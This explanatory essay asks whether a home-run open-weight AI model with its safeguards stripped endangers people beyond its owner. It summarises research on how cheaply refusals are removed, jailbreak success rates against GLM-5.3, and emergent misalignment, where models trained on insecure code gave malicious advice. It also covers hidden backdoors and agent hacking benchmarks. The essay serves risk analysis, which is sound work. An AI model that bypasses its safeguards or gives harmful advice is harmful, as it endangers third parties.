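# Whether a locally run AI system with its safeguards removed is a threat beyond its own machine

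## The claim and the parts of a locally run AI system

A locally run AI system is an AI program that runs on its user's own computer instead of on the servers of the company that made it. People set up such systems to keep their data private, to avoid paying for a subscription, or to get answers that commercial chatbots decline to give. Some also remove the failsafes and directives meant to stop the system from doing harm. The question is whether this puts anyone else in danger. A common answer is that it doesn't, because any harm is confined to that one computer and the owner can always unplug it.

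Ajax, an assistant that the YouTuber Felix Kjellberg (PewDiePie) presented around the start of October 2026, is a good example of such a system. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, Kjellberg took a small downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it further, removed its refusals and put it inside his own workspace program. It is supposed to run around the clock, searching the web and handling email and a calendar. He says he set limits on harm to oneself or other people, but it is unclear what those limits are in practice. Nobody outside the project could check as of October 2 because, as Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* reported, Ajax was not yet available to download and had no public benchmarks.

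Many similar models are already available. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. That figure counts uploads, many of which are probably variants of the same few models, so it doesn't show how many people run them. The reasons for running one are often ordinary. Users of commercial chatbots complain that they refuse innocuous requests, and NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) also mentions security research and police simulations of possible attacks.

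### The parts of a home system

The central part of a locally run AI system is a file of billions of numbers, called weights, each adjusted during training. The weights do nothing by themselves. Ordinary software loads them into the computer's memory and uses them to calculate a likely next fragment of text from the text it is given. It repeats this calculation many times to produce an answer.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's request, such as what role to play, what tone to take and what to decline. This is roughly what people mean by an AI's "directives". The prompt is text that is separate from the model's training, and on a home machine the owner can rewrite it.

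A model with only these parts can hold a conversation. To do anything else, it needs a harness, which is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. Tools are functions such as searching a folder, opening a web page or sending a message. A model that chooses and carries out actions through tools is an agent. Suppose the owner asks for the date of a dental appointment to be found and put in the calendar. The harness gives the model this request, the system prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a line of text in an agreed format that specifies a mailbox search. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text it gives the model. On the next pass, the model returns a line specifying a calendar entry, and the harness creates it. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary reply.

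Consumers can set up a locally run AI system without a laboratory. Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center* (October 2026) shows readers how to install an agent program, choose the apps it may connect to, and then pick a downloaded model that fits the computer's memory. The user also gives the agent permission to carry out tasks on its own, which is most of the appeal.

Assessing the danger is easier if the weights and the tools are considered separately. The weights hold the system's knowledge and skill, while the tools determine what it can act on. A person can remove the refusals from the weights without giving the system any new tools, or connect it to an email account without changing the weights.

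### What "locally built" can mean

Taken literally, building an AI at home would mean training one from scratch by collecting text, starting with random numbers and adjusting them until the model works. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A hobbyist can train a very small model, but it will have no refusals to remove unless the hobbyist adds them.

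People nearly always download an open-weight model instead, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Bengio and colleagues place such models on a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid interfaces for programmers, to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Here "built at home" means assembled at home, since a company has already paid for the training and the home computer only has to run the model. A stripped model is one whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed; the sharing sites usually label these "uncensored" or "abliterated".

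Some home programs only look local. The window and the harness run on the user's computer, but every request goes over the internet to a company's model in a data centre, and the company can inspect the request, block it or close the account. A single setting may determine which kind a program is. In the agent program that Tom's Guide recommends, the user opens the provider setting and selects "local", so the same installation could be either kind.

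Kjellberg's project involved both. He wanted to use output from an OpenAI model as training material, a practice known as distillation, and he says OpenAI banned him twice, restoring his account in between. "How did they even know?" he asked in his video, as Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI has not given its version of events, though its consumer terms do bar using output to build competing models, as Free Press Journal pointed out. Alibaba had no comparable way to stop him from removing the refusals from its model, because the file was already on his disk.

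The claim about home machines concerns downloaded open-weight models running on consumer hardware, meaning a computer with one or two graphics cards that a private person might own. Programs that send their requests to a company raise different questions, because the company monitors them.

### Which safeguards exist at home

The word "failsafe" loosely covers several different things. Some are in the model's weights, some are in the software around the model, and some exist only at the company that hosts it.

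| Safeguard | How it works | Present on a home machine? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A learned habit of declining harmful requests, held in the weights | Yes, if the developer trained them in | Anyone able to change the weights |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of each request | Only if the owner or the harness supplies one | The owner, by editing text |
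| Outside filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | Only if the owner installs them | The owner, by switching them off |
| Permission prompts | A pause before an action until a person approves it | Depends on the harness | The owner, in the settings |
| Provider monitoring and account bans | A company looks for misuse and cuts off users | No | Nobody has to: it was never there |
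| Off switch | Stopping the program or cutting the power | Yes | It stays with the owner |

Trained refusals are the only item here that takes some technique to remove, because a user can't simply change a setting or delete a line of text. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive, and worry more about the highly motivated few. Removal has become easier. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it once required a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Users can also download a copy of a model from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough additional training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the work onerous.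 They describe disabling outside filters as "trivial" for a user who has the model.

The layers also depend on one another. Researchers at the security company Mindgard got a powerful open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, to produce dangerous material by interfering with its system instructions, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This did not require changing the model's weights. Removing the directives is therefore different from removing the refusals, but it can weaken them.

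Permission prompts apply to a system's actions, not its words. An owner who clicks "approve" every time has the same system as one who turned the prompts off. Bengio and colleagues note that human oversight in general is limited by automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine proposes, and by how fast people can decide. They also note that sandboxing, which confines an agent so that it cannot directly affect anything outside a closed-off area, works well but prevents the agent from doing some of the jobs its owner wanted done.

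Provider monitoring is different because it ends when the model is downloaded, before anyone has removed anything. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so because the requests passed through its own systems. A local model works without an internet connection, and its developer cannot see what users type. The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes, even in unaltered copies. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o model after outside testing found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

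The off switch remains, and for many people it is the main source of reassurance. Cutting the power does stop the program on that computer. This helps an owner who notices that something has gone wrong and wants it to stop, but it does much less for a neighbour if the owner is asleep or is pleased with what the program is doing.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares an open-weight model to a helper that you "just get to take home", and told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". That seems right for safeguards that protect other people from the user, since the user can remove them all. But it is too strong for safeguards that protect the user from the program, because an owner who keeps the permission prompts and reads them has real protection against an agent's mistakes.

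### What "contained" means

People who say that the danger stops at the computer could mean two things. The weaker claim is that the program stays on the disk, with no copy elsewhere and no other machine running it. The stronger claim, which answers the everyday question, is that the system is *contained* in the sense that it leaves no one outside the household worse off than they would have been without it.

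A program can harm someone elsewhere without leaving its machine, for example through an email it wrote. It can also spread without harming anyone, as when a copy ends up on a friend's laptop and sits there unused. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an If Anyone Builds It essay about AI smarter than any human, describes a sealed-off system that acts through a woman named Alice, who carries out its advice. The essay assumes that she does many things she does not understand, which is a lot to assume of a small model on a home computer. But a program can have effects beyond its machine even without that assumption.

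Under the stronger definition, a system is uncontained if it puts other people in more danger than they would otherwise face. Calling a system uncontained in this sense does not blame it for what its owner does. The comparison excludes any harm the owner would have managed without the system's help. The definition also excludes harm to the owner and the family, which can be serious, because the claim is not that a stripped model is safe for the person using it.

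### The five premises

Some defenders of models with their safeguards removed argue from ownership rather than safety. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI* quotes a 2023 post by Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He also compared AI with his toaster, his car and his lighter. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals told NPR that criminals use AI models because models are tools, and criminals use tools. Both points may be fair, but neither shows that a model's effects stay on its owner's machine, just as owning a lighter doesn't prevent someone from burning down the house next door.

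The case for containment has to rest on facts about the machine. Put as strongly as possible, it has five premises:

1. **The system is weak because the machine is small.** A model that fits on a home computer is a fraction of the size of the ones in data centres, and too limited to do serious harm.
2. **Harm must leave through a network.** A program is only data in a box, and unless a connection carries something out, nobody outside can feel the effects.
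3. **The system cannot act on the outside world.** It puts text on a screen, and it has no hands, no money and no standing to sign anything.
4. **It cannot spread.** The weights are an enormous file that needs suitable hardware, so they will not slip from one computer to the next as a small virus does.
5. **One machine is only one machine.** If everything else fails, a single PC can do a single PC's worth of damage.

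The conclusion is that the system is contained, in the sense that nobody outside the household is worse off.

The premises about networks and action are meant to show that nothing harmful gets out of the machine. The premises about weakness, spreading and numbers are a fallback, meant to show that anything that does get out will do little harm. This makes the argument sturdier than it may look, because a defender can give up one premise and rely on another. But the fallback supports only the weaker conclusion that other people are in little danger, not that they are in none.

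None of the five concerns safeguards, although the everyday question was about removing them. The link between the two is an assumption, which worried and unworried people tend to share, that the safeguards were holding the danger back. These people then disagree only about whether the danger stays on the machine once the safeguards are gone. The assumption could be wrong in two ways. Perhaps the model was never able to do much harm, in which case removing the safeguards changes little. Or perhaps the harm could get past the safeguards all along, because clever wording defeats the refusals or because an agent makes a destructive mistake while carrying out a request that nobody would think to refuse.

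Testing the assumption requires a comparison, and Bengio and colleagues describe the usual one as marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is worth comparing a model with its safeguards removed to both the original model and what a person could do without any model. If the altered model gives an answer that the original withheld, but the same answer is on the first page of a web search, the two models differ a lot but the alteration adds almost nothing to the danger. Bengio and colleagues also caution against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still produce a large total increase.

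## What removing safeguards changes in a model

Whether the safeguards were holding the danger back depends on its source, which could be the model's willingness, capability or aims. Willingness is whether the model complies with harmful requests. Capability is whether it can do the task well enough for the result to be useful. "Aims" here refers only to whether its answers and actions tend toward harm that nobody asked for, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

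A model can be willing, capable or malicious without being the other two, though people often picture a model with its safeguards removed as all three. If someone asks a home system for an email that impersonates a bank, a model that declines is unwilling, and one that writes an email full of obvious mistakes is willing but not very capable. A model with harmful aims might add a fraudulent link to an ordinary letter to the owner's landlord.

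People remove a model's refusals by altering its weights directly or by training it further. The goal is to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but either method might also change what the model can do or how it tends to behave.

### Willingness

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tested models that anyone can download. The study started from 8,608 repositories whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that safeguards had been removed. From these, Sokhansanj picked 20 models that can run on high-end consumer hardware and that cover the main families and sizes, then added five unmodified models for comparison.

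Every model received the same 50 prompts, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation. Nearly all were plain requests without trick wording. Sokhansanj avoided the standard sets of test prompts because people who remove models' safeguards may have used those prompts to do it, which would make the models look more compliant than they are. Another AI model, GPT-5, then sorted the answers. On a sample of 300 answers, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied.

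On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Compliance rose especially sharply for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), from roughly zero to more than 75%. It rose least for prompts asking for biased or stereotyped content.

Size, usually stated as the number of parameters (the model's weights), made no consistent difference. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, above many larger ones. A model small enough for a home computer is therefore no harder to make compliant than a large one.

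The 19.2% figure probably overstates how often a typical unmodified model complies, because one of the five complied with 39% of requests and the others with 18% or less. The study also compares two groups of models instead of each model before and after its safeguards were removed. It counted partial answers as compliance and did not score whether the answers would work. It is therefore good evidence of models' willingness to answer, but very little evidence of their capability.

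Anthropic's researchers found a similar result in GLM-5.3, a much larger and newer open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. As released, it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own Claude models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After the researchers weakened its refusals, it declined only 6% of harmful requests, and a smaller version called Flash declined 14%. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in the comparison, but the drop in refusals is consistent with what Sokhansanj found.

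Refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which further training on harmless material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. If someone trains a downloaded model on their own emails so that it copies their style, the model might lose some of its refusals without their noticing.

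### Capability

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared open-weight models before and after removing their refusals, to measure willingness and capability separately. They used Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, with models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The researchers measured capability with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, but they cover knowledge also relevant to weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers checked which of the four options the model rated as most probable instead of asking it to write an answer, so a refusal couldn't hide its capability. To measure willingness, they wrote a separate set of openly harmful questions and counted how often the model complied.

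Removing the refusals hardly changed the knowledge scores. In the Llama family, these ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without refusals. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the modified ones.

The researchers then multiplied the two numbers to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

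The "safety gap" is the difference between this figure before and after removal. As a rough illustration, suppose the smallest and largest Llama both complied with 5% of harmful requests before removal and 95% afterwards. The smallest would go from about 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) to about 0.52 (0.55 × 0.95), and the largest from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The gap is wider for the large model because it had more knowledge to begin with, even though removal raised compliance equally in both.

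Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because the larger ones had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. Anyone who tested only the originals would conclude that a 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe as a tiny one. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

The product is a crude measure, though. A model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly, so at 95% compliance it would score about 0.24. Answering a multiple-choice question about a virus is also much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. The researchers acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy, and that it may overstate the danger if models do worse on harmful questions than on harmless ones. They would also want to test more than two model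 families before calling the widening gap a general pattern. The safer conclusion is that removing a model's safeguards leaves its knowledge roughly unchanged.

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process enormous amounts of text. Developers add refusals later. Removing the refusals gives users access to whatever the model already knows, but it can't add facts the model never learned.

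Removing safeguards can make a model worse. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained models to comply, the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Altering the weights directly caused little or no loss. Neither method made the models more capable.

Further training is different because it can teach a model new things. To see how far this could go, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, security exercises built around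 deliberately vulnerable systems.

The retrained gpt-oss was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk in biology and cybersecurity. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. On this evidence, the release seemed to add little risk.

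The attacker in this exercise had OpenAI's staff, methods and computers, so a hobbyist starting from the same file in 2025 would probably have got less out of it. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the finding applies to one family of models at one time. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this model, released in June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. The gpt-oss result therefore can't show how dangerous a newer model would be after similar training.

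An attacker can combine an uncensored model with a more capable one that still has its safeguards. Sokhansanj cites a team that used two such models to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A weak uncensored model run at home may therefore matter more in combination with other tools than its test scores suggest.

### Aims

Some kinds of training seem to affect more than a model's willingness to comply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe research in which training a model for one harmful purpose made it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious advice when asked about other subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment, after the title of a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues.

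Removing refusals makes a model more obedient and more likely to give users what they asked for. The models in the insecure-code experiment did close to the opposite of what people want when they remove a model's safeguards. They gave users something they had not asked for and presumably didn't want, which makes such a model a danger to its own user as well as to other people.

Whether removing a model's safeguards can also produce emergent misalignment probably depends on the method. Altering the weights directly to suppress refusals gives the model no harmful examples to learn from. Retraining it on compliant answers to harmful requests provides such examples, so this method is closer to the experiment with insecure code. But in those answers the model helps the person who asked, whereas code with undisclosed security holes works against that person.

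The large tests of stripped models don't settle whether removing safeguards makes a model hostile. Sokhansanj scored answers to harmful requests, so a model that volunteered malicious advice about cooking or money would not have stood out. Dombrowski and colleagues asked harmless trivia questions, but a wrong answer about a film director isn't evidence of hostility. Sokhansanj also found that compliance rose least for biased content. This is weak evidence against hostility, since one might expect a large rise there if stripping made models worse in every respect. It seems reasonable to treat a stripped model as an obedient tool by default, and to be less confident about one whose training nobody has described.

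Someone who downloads a model with its refusals already removed could also get other changes, which a few ordinary conversations would be unlikely to reveal. Casper and colleagues point out that different people often modify an open-weight model in many stages, and that any stage could introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions.

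### Models with little to remove

For some tasks, removing even a leading model's refusals adds little danger, because the model doesn't refuse those tasks anyway. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks useful for either research or harm. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

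CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 does have some safeguards, although the evidence above suggests otherwise on its own. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and gave it 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. These tricks also often made its answers less detailed.

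CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from the ExploitBench test. Each task was to write a working attack that exploits a known flaw in the software engine behind Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, probably because nothing in the tasks sounded criminal. Security professionals write such attacks to show that a flaw is serious and needs fixing, and a criminal's request can look exactly the same as theirs. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with an attack when the request isn't openly malicious.

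GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not test any model with its safeguards removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

The effect of removing a model's safeguards depends on how a request is presented, which a careful user can control. If someone states a criminal purpose, the original model usually refuses and the modified copy usually complies. If the same person describes the job as routine security testing, the original may already comply, in which case removing the safeguards adds nothing.

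Even when a model refuses a request, users may be able to get past its safeguards without changing its weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. These are again a competitor's tests, and CAISI found the older GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to the techniques it tried, so the results evidently depend on which techniques the testers choose.

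Refusals still stop casual misuse, and Sokhansanj's unmodified models refused nearly all requests for fraud and other harmful instructions. But anyone worried about a neighbour's model with its safeguards removed has almost as much reason to worry about an unaltered copy of a capable model.

### Whether developers can prevent removal

Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards into a model so that later changes to the weights don't easily undo them. A related method, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The results so far are poor. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and Dombrowski and colleagues cite research that found tamper-resistant safeguards relatively brittle.

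Developers can at best make removing safeguards expensive, and it is currently cheap. Sokhansanj mentions a team that used technology available in 2024 to remove most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Raising the price for most people would not help much, because one person who pays it can share a copy without safeguards with everyone else. A tamper-resistant model would have to withstand the most skilled and determined person who tries to remove its safeguards, for as long as copies exist.

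Some models may be harder to strip of safeguards than others. Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of the modified models that Sokhansanj found from before March 2025 but only 1.4% of the later ones, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialised training for reasoning may embed its safeguards more deeply. Another possibility is that fewer people wanted an uncensored Phi, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

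Developers can also delay a release to work on safety. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Anthropic's later tests suggest that Z.ai's work during the delay did not make the refusals hard to remove.

Filtering the training data is more promising because it limits what the model can do, rather than what it is willing to do. If a developer removes dangerous material before pretraining, the model never learns it, so removing the model's refusals doesn't expose it. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues count it among the studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the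 model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why results differ, since developers often don't publish how much they removed. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as producing offensive text. Larger models may learn more from each document, and it is unclear whether they would need much more thorough filtering. It is also unclear whether a model could infer some of the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains.

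Filtering training data also limits only what a model learns in training. If the harness includes web search, the model can look up the material the developer removed. Filtering still helps, because a model without the background may not interpret that material correctly, but it protects less against an agent with web search than against a model that can only answer from its weights.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking because it does less damage to the model's usefulness. Most people who use a model for letters, homework or programming would never notice that it knew little about dangerous viruses. Hacking depends on the same understanding of software that makes a model useful to programmers. Finding a flaw starts with the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a developer can't remove the ability to exploit flaws without damaging the ability to repair them.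 Bengio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and coding is one of the most commercially valuable things that models do. Some developers are strengthening this ability instead of filtering it out. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to become better at finding security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

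## How capable a system on one machine can be

The first premise of the case for containment is that a system on a small machine must be weak. This holds for a model trained at home but is much less certain for a downloaded one.

### Training a model from scratch

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published nanochat, a compact program that goes through every stage of building a chatbot, from raw text to a web page for talking to it. The cheapest full run cost about $100 and took about four hours on a rented server with eight data-centre processors, so it wasn't quite home training. The finished model has around half a billion parameters. It can write a short poem or answer an easy question, but it gets basic facts wrong, and Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

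A model like that is no use to a criminal. Spending ten times as much produces a more coherent model that can solve simple math and programming problems, but people can download far more capable models for free. Any serious danger from a home system therefore comes from downloaded weights, which take far less computation to run than to train.

### How much memory a model needs

The main limit on running a model at home is memory. For the model to work at a comfortable speed, all its weights should fit in the memory of the graphics card. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the space they take up is:

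memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to the newsletter *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), so at 4 bits it needs about 377 GB, or sixteen such cards. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at 4 bits it needs 160 GB, or seven cards.

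| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical larger desktop model | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |

These figures cover only the weights. The software also stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed, and these take up more memory as the text gets longer. An agent that reads web pages and long files needs much more memory for them than a short chat does. On a 24 GB card, the 27-billion-parameter model leaves about 10 GB for these results.

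GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. This reduces the calculation but not the storage, because the next token may need a different 40 billion. An owner could keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory instead, which is cheaper per gigabyte but slower. The speed then depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the weights it needs:

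tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB, all of which must be read from memory for each token. If ordinary memory delivers 100 GB per second, the model produces at most five tokens per second. That is tolerable for a short letter, but generating 100 million tokens would take more than seven months. A few expensive desktop computers have several hundred gigabytes of faster memory that the graphics processor can use, so a determined enthusiast can run some very large models at home, but most people cannot.

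### What quantisation costs

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the software rounds each weight to one of a few levels. It reduces the rounding error by handling the weights in small blocks and choosing a suitable scale for each, but the remaining errors still carry through the whole calculation.

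Storing a model's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 seems to reduce its performance only a little. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. The 8-bit copy reproduced the scores Z.ai reported on a science test and a mathematics test. Going down to 4 bits usually reduces performance more, and going lower still can damage a model badly. People accept the loss because a large model with coarse weights usually outperforms a smaller one with precise weights that takes up the same space.

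CAISI ran its copy on data-centre processors with Z.ai's recommended settings. A home user who compresses the same model to fit in less memory may therefore get a weaker system than the one CAISI tested.

### Renting a server

Someone whose computer is too small can rent a bigger one. GLM-5.3 has the same base of roughly 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so it needs about as much memory. At 8 bits, the full model's weights should need more than twice the 306 GB that Tom's Hardware reports, which is close to what Flash would need. The suggested hardware, eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors, is about right for the full model. The processors would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but renting all eight costs about $30 an hour.

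Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for criminals than Tom's Hardware suggests. The site calculates that generating 100 million tokens this way would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, and says the expense may be their biggest obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of such a run at about $46 for GLM-5.2, at the developer's advertised prices.

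The two estimates differ so much partly because Tom's Hardware assumes that one user has the whole server and generates one stream of text, whereas a company selling access spreads the cost of a server over many requests at once. Another reason is that much of the text an agent processes is text it reads, which is cheaper than text it writes. Someone who wants a copy without safeguards may have to rent a private server and pay more than $46, but could run several tasks on it at once. They would not need to remove the refusals themselves, because *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. A price of a few thousand dollars will deter a curious teenager more than it will deter a gang that expects to steal millions.

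A model on a rented server also runs in a data centre with a permanent internet connection. The customer can't unplug the server, and the model may keep running after the home computer is off. The company that owns the server can shut it down, but only if it finds out what the customer is doing.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A closed model's developer keeps its weights private, so people can use it only through the developer's service or its partners. The strongest models have been closed, and researchers often measure in months how far open-weight models lag behind them. They take a new open-weight model, find the closed model with similar scores, and count the time between the two releases.

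AISI did this for hacking with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge to others that call for more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

The second kind of test required models to carry out a whole attack. In a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to about step 11 on average, roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks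 the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's four-month figure for hacking falls in the same range. On overall ability, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

A short lag can still leave a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's software engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The gap depends on the subject. On school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

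PortBench is also useful because CAISI keeps its questions private, so developers can't train on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Public test scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got further than GLM-5.2. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also completed the attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route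 to the end that its designers built in.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would match that jump in ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview. In an analysis published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities to Mythos Preview.

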